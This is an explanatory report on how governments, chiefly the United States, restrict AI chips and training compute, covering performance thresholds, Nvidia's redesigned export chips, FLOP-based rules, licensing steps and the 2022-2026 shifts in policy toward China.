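# Compute controls on AI development: how they are designed and enforced, and what they do to trust and the economy

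## What compute controls are and why governments use them

Compute controls are legal limits on who may buy, rent or use the computing power, or "compute", needed to develop AI. This power comes from AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, which are designed to do many calculations at once and which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The United States runs the largest set of controls. Since October 2022 it has required a government permit for sales of the most capable AI chips to China. Since November 2026 it has also required one for chips in foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China. Other measures, such as those in Europe, apply to any developer whose training runs pass a given size, whatever its nationality.

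### What training and running an AI system takes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI system, which skilled people combine: data, algorithms and computing power. During training, a program feeds the system text, images or other data and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

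A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If each chip sustained 40% of that speed, one chip would take about 8,000 years to finish such a run, and 20,000 chips would take about five months.

Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less computing power than training it. Perhaps a few dozen chips can run one copy of a large model. But popular services answer millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. A country short of chips can therefore train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them.

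Demand for chips also keeps growing. The computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. This accounts for much of the effectiveness of sales controls, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying.

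### Why computing power is easier to restrict than data or ideas

Data and algorithms are hard to regulate because anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a research paper can easily copy it, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them governable.

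A large AI data centre is hard to hide (*detectability*). A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, and it sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. Satellite images can reveal such buildings but not what the computers inside are doing. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so a sighting alone doesn't establish that a site is used for AI. A determined state could also hide a data centre by building it underground, at a higher cost.

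Chips are *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. A seller can refuse to ship, and a data-centre owner can cut off a customer. But companies can also rent chips they don't hold, so blocking shipments to Beijing does not by itself stop a Beijing firm from using the same chips in Malaysia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast of January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

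Compute is *quantifiable*, meaning that officials can count chips, check their speed and memory, and set limits as numbers. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nobody has a comparable measure for talent. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

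Few firms can make an advanced AI chip (*supply chain concentration*), so a government needs only a handful of companies to comply. Sastry and colleagues rated computing power high on all four properties and rated no other input high on any of them.

Most product law targets harmful use rather than inputs. The argument for controlling inputs in AI is that a finished model is hard to contain. Thieves can steal its weights, or its developer can publish them, and then anyone with a modest number of chips can run it undetected. Training a frontier model still requires an industrial site. The argument is weaker for small specialised models, some of which could be dangerous in biology or military use but need little computing power, so compute controls will mostly miss them.

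### Who makes the chips

The research organisation Epoch AI counts Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon as the four largest designers of AI chips, with Nvidia far ahead. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, and Samsung is a distant second. TSMC depends on machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power outside China, and many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have relied on such providers.

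Supply is tightest for memory and packaging. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment use much of the remaining processor output. A country that wants to replace Nvidia's chips with its own therefore needs large quantities of memory and packaging as well as a factory that can print small circuits.

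Because so few firms control chip production, US law also affects sales between other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under US export controls if its makers relied on certain US technology or software, so a sale from Taiwan to China can need US government permission. It is uncertain how long production will stay this concentrated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that this period is ending. He cites estimates that control features inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely, which is about as long as he expects the period to last.

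### Denying a rival and limiting everyone

Governments restrict computing power either to deny it to a rival or to limit dangerous development by anyone, including domestic firms. Public debate often conflates these aims. The US rules of October 2022 serve the first. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes them as a response to China's acquisition of chips and supercomputer parts for military modernisation. The executive order with the 10²⁶ threshold served the second aim, and applied to American companies until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act also serves the second aim, placing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Researchers have proposed going much further, with an international registry of AI chips, caps on training, or a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.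 In April 2026, Ansari described such international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

An export ban serves denial by reducing the number of chips that reach China, but it can also make a wider limit on AI training harder to achieve. It gives Beijing a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and if China succeeds, any later agreement to cap training will have to cover factories beyond the reach of US and allied law. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of compute governance and report that concern grew after a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip appeared in Huawei phones in 2023. The evidence that the ban is driving China's effort is weak, since China was pursuing chip independence long before October 2022.

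Selling chips does not settle the conflict either. It may keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, but it also gives those developers more computing power and increases the total, which nobody caps. A strict limit on American developers alone slows them and lets a rival outside the limit catch up.

Sometimes the same control can serve both aims. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield's description of the US controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for top AI chips, and if fewer parties held those chips, fewer would have to be brought into an agreement. Still, we can't judge whether a control works without knowing which aim it is meant to serve.

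### Who acts in the US system

Congress gives the government the legal power to impose these controls. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the main statute for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Act gives the Commerce Department authority over the export and transfer of items, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the detailed regulations. It is disputed whether renting out a chip's capacity counts as an export or transfer. The House passed a bill to add remote access to the statute, which the bureau supported. In November 2026, before the bill had been enacted, the government restricted remote access by regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau's announcement credited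 the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

Commerce's export bureau also decides on licences, investigates violations and imposes civil penalties. The Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations as crimes.

An export licence is a government permit for a particular sale, and whether officials grant one depends heavily on their review policy. They refuse by default under a presumption of denial, but weigh each application on its merits under case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, a large change in policy, although the chips still required a licence.

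The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. The restrictions applied only to the listed parties, which left a gap for their subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended them to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the department suspended the extension that November, after trade negotiations with China. It has since prolonged the suspension, according to a notice listed in PRIA's *Commerce Bureau Reviews Export Tech Explanation Form*.

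### The main US steps since 2022

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding over the long term "in fits and starts". This uneven pace confused exporters. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, some companies may have thought it was relaxing the controls more broadly. National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) explains that an older requirement, the headquarters test, stayed in force throughout. Under this test, a buyer's treatment depends on where its headquarters or ultimate parent company is located, even if the buyer operates elsewhere.

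| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce restricts sales to China of the most capable AI chips and of advanced chipmaking equipment | Sastry and colleagues |
| October 2023 | Commerce extends the controls to weaker chips and more countries, and adds the headquarters test | Mondaq; National Law Review |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing by tiers of countries | Morrison Foerster |
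| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| Summer 2025 | The administration reverses its April block on Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market, and seeks 15% of the revenue | Public statements by Nvidia and President Trump |
| January 2026 | Commerce opens sales of the H200 and similar chips to China to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
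| 31 May 2026 | Commerce confirms that the headquarters test still applies | National Law Review |
| 19 November 2026 | New rule covers rented computing power, adds licence requirements for five countries and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

### Three kinds of trust

Compute controls depend on trust and also affect it. Trust here involves three different relationships, and a measure that helps one can damage another.

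Public trust is people's willingness to rely on AI systems and their confidence that the companies and agencies policing those systems are competent and honest. People can have one without the other. For example, someone may feel safer because regulators watch large training runs, yet suspect that those regulators will pry into private work or favour the biggest firms.

Allies and customers need a different assurance, that the supplier state will keep selling to them on stable terms. The AI Diffusion Rule weakened that assurance. Partner governments protested, and Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* reports that Commerce later said the rule would have undermined diplomatic relationships. Buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the five countries in the November 2026 rule, have new reason to wonder how long any terms will last.

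Trust between rival governments is each one's confidence that the other will keep a commitment and is not secretly preparing to break it. It does not require goodwill, and inspection can provide much of it, as in arms control. Without inspection, each side has to judge the other's motives from its conduct. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that Beijing criticised Washington's AI chip guidance of 31 May 2026, although lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction.

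## Deciding which chips and training runs to cover

A compute control needs a threshold, which can apply either to hardware or to training. A hardware threshold covers chips or data centres above a given capacity. Export rules use hardware thresholds because an exporter can look up a chip's speed but can't know what the buyer will train on it. The European Union and several US states use training thresholds, which cover any model whose training takes more than a given number of operations.

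### Measuring a chip

The full formula for total processing performance is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that if a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The formula excludes the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros.

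Nvidia's published speeds already count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers gives its total processing performance (TPP). The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and either figure gives a TPP of about 15,830.

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to evade. A manufacturer could cut an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP just under 4,000, and sell four times as many. The rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Each smaller chip would have the same density as the H100, about 19.

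The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote its original limits after receiving 43 public comments, including a complaint that only a small group of specialists could understand them. The revised rule took effect in November 2023 and has two tiers:

- The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

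In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added another pair of limits for sales to China. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second (GB/s) qualify for case-by-case review. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2023 limits | January 2026 limits |
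|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below both tiers | Below both |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19 | 3,350 | Upper tier | Below both |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19 | 4,800 | Upper tier | Below both |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 22 | 8,000 | Upper tier | Above both |

These figures follow from Nvidia's published specifications for the standard server versions. The B200's density is an estimate, because Nvidia has not published the chip's exact area.

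The January 2026 limits seem to be based more on the products then on sale than on any judgement about how much computing power is dangerous. The bureau gave two examples of chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's published speeds, so a limit of 20,000 would have allowed Nvidia's chip but excluded AMD's.

### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

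The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia could escape the rule by lowering either number, and it cut the connection speed to 400 GB/s in the A800 and H800, its modified versions of the A100 and H100. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP, though it lost most of its capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters in scientific computing but hardly at all in AI.

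Slower connections between chips slow training, because thousands of chips have to exchange results after each adjustment to the model. Programmers can partly work around this. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a few thousand H800 chips and organised the work so that the slow connections delayed it less.

The 2023 revision dropped the connection-speed condition and added a limit on performance density. A high TPP was now enough to bring a chip under control, which ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. Nvidia responded with three chips that each fell just short of a limit. According to specifications that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, the L2 had a TPP of 1,544 (the limit was 1,600), the L20 had a density of 3.14 (the limit was 3.2), and the H20 had a TPP of 2,368 (the limit was 2,400). Nvidia kept the H20's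 density low by using the H100's large piece of silicon with many of the circuits switched off.

Since the rule no longer limited connections, Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s connection speed, and faster memory than the H100. A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each fragment, so memory speed often determines how fast the answer appears. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is poor for training, but its fast memory lets it run a finished model well. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise the controls for ignoring a chip's memory size and bandwidth.

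Officials restricted memory in stages. A December 2024 rule covered high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, but not memory already packaged with a processor. In April 2025, as Nvidia told its investors, the government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection bandwidth. The administration reversed its block on the H20 that summer. In January 2026, the bureau added a memory limit to the regulation itself and reserved the easier review for chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Nvidia therefore gains little from designing another chip just under the new limits.

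A fixed limit on chip performance becomes more restrictive each year as the best chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the fastest chip an exporter can offer under the 2023 limits is still the H20. By 2025, Nvidia's most powerful chip, the B300, had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Permission to sell the H200 cut the gap to 3.54 times. The gap would have been the same under the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, because that chip has the same TPP as the H200.

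Those ratios probably exaggerate a Chinese developer's disadvantage. The B300 reaches its highest TPP with 4-bit numbers, which developers use more for running models than for training them. At 8 bits, its TPP is closer to 2.3 times the H200's. Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them if the price is low enough, and the B300 offers only 2.57 times as much TPP per dollar as the H200.

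### Thresholds on training runs

Engineers estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of weights used for each word fragment by the number of fragments in the training data, and then by six. Each weight needs six operations per fragment, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion weights for each fragment and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP).

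Governments have attached very different duties to such totals. The lowest thresholds come from treaty proposals. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
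| 10²⁶ | US executive order of October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government |
| 10²⁶ | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Obtain a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents; large developers also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
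| 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft |
| 10²⁴ | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | Stop: training above this size is banned |
| 10²² | The same draft | Accept monitoring of the training run |

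Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. As a result, no US export control now depends on the size of a training run.

The right level for a threshold depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If developers then have to test the model and report accidents, a regulator can set the threshold low and accept that it will catch some harmless models. A ban at the same level would do far more harm because it would prohibit those models. The draft treaty's limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can download and that fell well below the EU threshold.

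The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", but its developer can dispute this. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it considers the model equally capable.

A single compute threshold works badly for small specialised models, so the 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives military examples that fall far below any of these thresholds. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is used to train software that finds the radar and missile equipment on US and allied destroyers.

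Gupta and Reddie conclude that governments should define dangerous uses and test models directly for those uses. That would work for domestic developers, because a government can compel them to hand over their models. It does little to help an export official decide whether to approve a chip shipment, because the buyer may not have built the model yet and would not submit a finished model to the US government.

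### What 12 million TPP can train

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power combines the two approaches. It measures hardware, but the Bureau of Industry and Security chose the limit with models in mind. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states the purpose as keeping certain buyers from a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced" models. The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that operate as one.

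A limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. This is close to the estimate of roughly 760 in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* and the TechCrunch count of about 750 cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit allows only 333 B200s.

At 16 bits, 758 H100s have a combined peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They never sustain it, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported that it achieved between 38% and 43% of peak speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. At 40%, the 758 chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, with these results:

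- 10²⁴ FLOP takes 39 days.
- 10²⁵ FLOP takes 386 days, or a little over a year.
- 10²⁶ FLOP takes about ten and a half years.

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve those times, if the developer kept the chips equally busy. Even then, a company at the limit could not realistically train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. The company could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for that model, which 758 chips would supply in five months.

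A FLOP threshold limits total computation, however long the developer takes, while a TPP threshold limits the speed of computation. Under a TPP threshold, a developer can still reach any total by taking longer, but the limit continues to apply after training, when the developer wants to offer the model to customers. ChinaTalk judges the 12 million figure low enough to cover large services that run finished models, as well as training.

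### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

The main objection to FLOP thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when a legislature set its threshold at that number may later need only 10²⁵, and the law will no longer cover it.

Estimates of the speed of this change vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI, compared published language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. On the central estimate, a tenfold reduction takes 27 months; across the interval, it takes from 17 months to nearly four years. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, put the current rate at about fourfold a year,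 which would mean a tenfold reduction in 20 months. His figure is weaker evidence because he didn't publish a method, although he can see unpublished work that outside researchers can't.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues at MIT questioned whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. They tested individual improvements in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the gain that Epoch AI had measured. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small models had therefore improved much more slowly than Epoch's rate implied. If that pattern holds, low thresholds, such as those in the treaty proposals, will erode more slowly than high ones.

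Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and so acquires part of its ability for a fraction of the cost. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several small models trained on about 800,000 examples, produced largely by its R1 model. A FLOP threshold that counts only the small model's own training will miss such models. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

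Developers also use more computing power after training. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model solved more mathematics problems when it spent longer on each answer. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how many chips their owners can afford to run. Limits on training operations don't account for this difference, but limits on chips do, because longer answers need more chips. ChinaTalk likewise points out that a company still needs computing power to offer distilled or stolen models to many users.

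Efficiency gains let some capable models stay below a compute threshold, while growing budgets push other models over it. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. In March 2023, GPT-4 was the only one. A regulator that never changes the threshold can end up supervising more and more models and still miss some of the dangerous ones.

Defenders of compute controls reply that efficiency also helps the developers with the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a better method lets a small developer reach an ability that was previously beyond it, and lets a large developer go further still. The large developer therefore tends to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and has some time to prepare defences before others catch up. The MIT results strengthen this reply, since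 they suggest that some improvements help more when training at larger scale.

The argument that better training methods help the leaders too is a good defence of export controls, whose purpose is to keep a rival behind. If the United States has ten times China's computing power and both use the same methods, better methods don't close the gap in resources. But this argument doesn't justify a threshold meant to limit everyone. The concern there is that someone could build a model with a particular dangerous ability, and each gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips needed to build one, however far ahead the leaders are. The leaders' head start reduces that danger only if someone uses it to build defences.

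Legislators can provide for thresholds to be updated. The European Commission can amend its threshold as technology develops, and California requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. In *Part III* of a study of AI chips with built-in means of proving how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect an international agreement to need the same flexibility. They regard any technical threshold as imperfect but workable, provided that the agreement's members monitor and renegotiate it.

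Letting officials revise limits also creates a risk that they will loosen them. Gupta and Reddie argue that this has already happened with chips. They say the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so when it decided to allow H200 exports to China, it did not have to show that the danger had passed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would reduce the need for revision by restricting research into more efficient training, so that its thresholds stay effective for longer.

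## Licensing the export of chips

An exporter needs a licence to sell a chip that exceeds the US limits. The licensing decision depends on the chip, the buyer, the place of delivery and the intended use.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a Chinese internet company orders 10,000 H200s. It could take delivery in Shanghai or at a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

The exporter first classifies the chip. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) puts it in the upper tier of the 2023 limits. The regulations label this tier 3A090.a and the lower tier 3A090.b. Servers that contain such chips are also controlled, under the label 4A090.

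Next, the exporter looks up the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, so delivery to Shanghai needs a licence. Malaysia is not on that list. Before the November 2026 rule added Malaysia and four other countries, officials did not enforce a licence requirement there based on destination alone.

Under the headquarters test, the exporter needs a licence to sell to the subsidiary in Malaysia or anywhere else, because its ultimate parent is in China. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, because a local address doesn't show who controls a company. But the test doesn't cover a Malaysian-owned data centre that rents H200s to the same Chinese company.

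The exporter then checks the end use. If it knows that a chip is meant for a weapons programme, a Chinese military user or certain supercomputers, it may need a licence even if the chip is below the performance limits. It also checks every party to the sale against the Entity List.

Finally, Commerce consults the Defense, Energy and State Departments and applies the review policy, which has favoured the Shanghai delivery since the Bureau of Industry and Security published its January 2026 rule.

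| Buyer of H200s | Route | Officials' starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in Shanghai | From the United States | Case-by-case review, if the exporter supplies the required certifications |
| The same company in Shanghai | Directly from Taiwan | Presumption of denial |
| Its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur | Any | Presumption of denial |
| French-owned company in Paris, for its own use | Any | No licence needed in practice |

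The bureau did not explain why a subsidiary abroad should face a stricter policy than its parent in China. The difference is hard to defend on security grounds, because US officials can probably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in Shanghai.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Many of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule still covers such a chip if it meets three conditions:

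- The chip exceeds the performance limits.
- Its makers used certain US technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology.
- The chip is going to a destination or a company that the rule covers, such as a buyer with a Chinese parent.

Almost every advanced chip meets the second condition. TSMC's factories use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers rely on American software from Cadence and Synopsys.

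The US government has little direct power over a Taiwanese factory, so it relies on the threat that the Commerce Department could cut off the US machines, spare parts and software the factory continues to need. That threat works well against TSMC but poorly against Chinese manufacturers, which already face restrictions on much of this equipment. In May 2025 the department warned that Huawei had probably produced its Ascend AI chips in breach of US rules and that companies using them risked penalties, but Huawei kept producing them.

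### Near-total denial, 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 policy rested on two assumptions: that the performance limits would cover the chips that mattered, and that Chinese developers could not use chips located outside China. Nvidia weakened the first by redesigning its chips to stay under the limits, and foreign cloud companies weakened the second by renting their chips to Chinese customers. The original rule also left Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries largely free to buy chips until the headquarters test took effect in November 2023.

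The policy of denial partly achieved its aim. Chinese companies had no general legal route to buy an H100 or a B200, so they had to rent the chips or turn to smugglers. The policy also gave exporters a fairly simple rule to follow, unlike the policies that replaced it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to close these gaps by requiring licences worldwide for upper-tier chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers:

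- Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy with few restrictions.
- China and the other arms-embargoed countries, along with Macau, faced a presumption of denial.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, had a quota of 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count against a country's quota. Large cloud companies could build outside the quotas if they obtained trusted status. An American company with that status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

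The quotas reflected doubt that officials could identify every foreign buyer who would resell chips or rent them to a Chinese company. Capping the total in each country also limited how many chips could leak. But this meant rationing chips to friendly countries, and it assumed that they would accept the limit because they had no other good supplier.

That assumption was never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, partly because of the damage to relations with partner governments. Nobody knows whether the rule's quotas would have reduced diversion. Diversion remained a problem, and all five countries that became subject to new licence requirements in November 2026 had been in the rule's middle tier.

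### Conditional sale and the H20

The Trump administration instead chose to allow sales of weaker chips to China on terms it set, after first imposing a ban. In April 2025, Commerce began to require a licence for the H20, telling Nvidia that buyers might use the chip in a Chinese supercomputer. In July, Nvidia reported that officials had promised to grant licences. In August, President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* attributes this arrangement to an agreement with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

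The revenue share was legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the Commerce Department from charging a fee for considering a licence application. In August of that year, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the share into effect.

Chinese officials also discouraged purchases. They summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and pressed companies to justify buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

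### The January 2026 H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20. The rule that followed in January required exporters to meet a long list of conditions before officials would review an application case by case.

The best-known condition is a volume cap. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States, measured by TPP. The count runs from when the chip first went on sale to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by then, it could seek licences for 500,000. The cap becomes looser the longer a chip has been on sale. It also applies to each product separately, so it does not limit the total computing power that China can buy.

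The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that production for China will not take factory capacity from chips of a similar or more advanced generation meant for American users. The second certification covers chip factories but doesn't mention high-bandwidth memory or packaging, where supply is tightest.

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from each shipment before export, and the test must take place on US soil. The laboratory chooses the sample and must not have a financial stake in the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the purpose as verifying "performance and security", but under the regulation the laboratory only has to confirm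 specifications such as TPP and memory bandwidth. The test can catch an exporter that ships a faster chip than it declared, but it can't show how the buyer will use the chip.

Customer checks are meant to deal with that risk. The exporter must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use;
- describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers;
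- list any customers in China, Russia and six other countries, or with parent companies there, that will rent the chips remotely;
- verify that a buyer who rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.

Most of this information has to come from the Chinese buyer. The bureau promised to confirm the relevant parts routinely but did not commit to a particular method, such as site visits. It expected the new policy to add about 100 applications a year.

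The administration also placed a 25% tariff on H200s that enter the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Under the separate licensing rule, only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so Nvidia has to bring Taiwanese-made chips into the country before sending them to China. The government can then tax the chips as imports, which avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes.

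### What followed the H200 rule

Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By number of chips, that is more than 17 times the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given India or Switzerland through 2027. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, although the list does not itself prohibit exports to them. The roundup also cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that some of the approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. These findings cast doubt on the customer checks, though they don't prove that anyone used the chips for military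 work.

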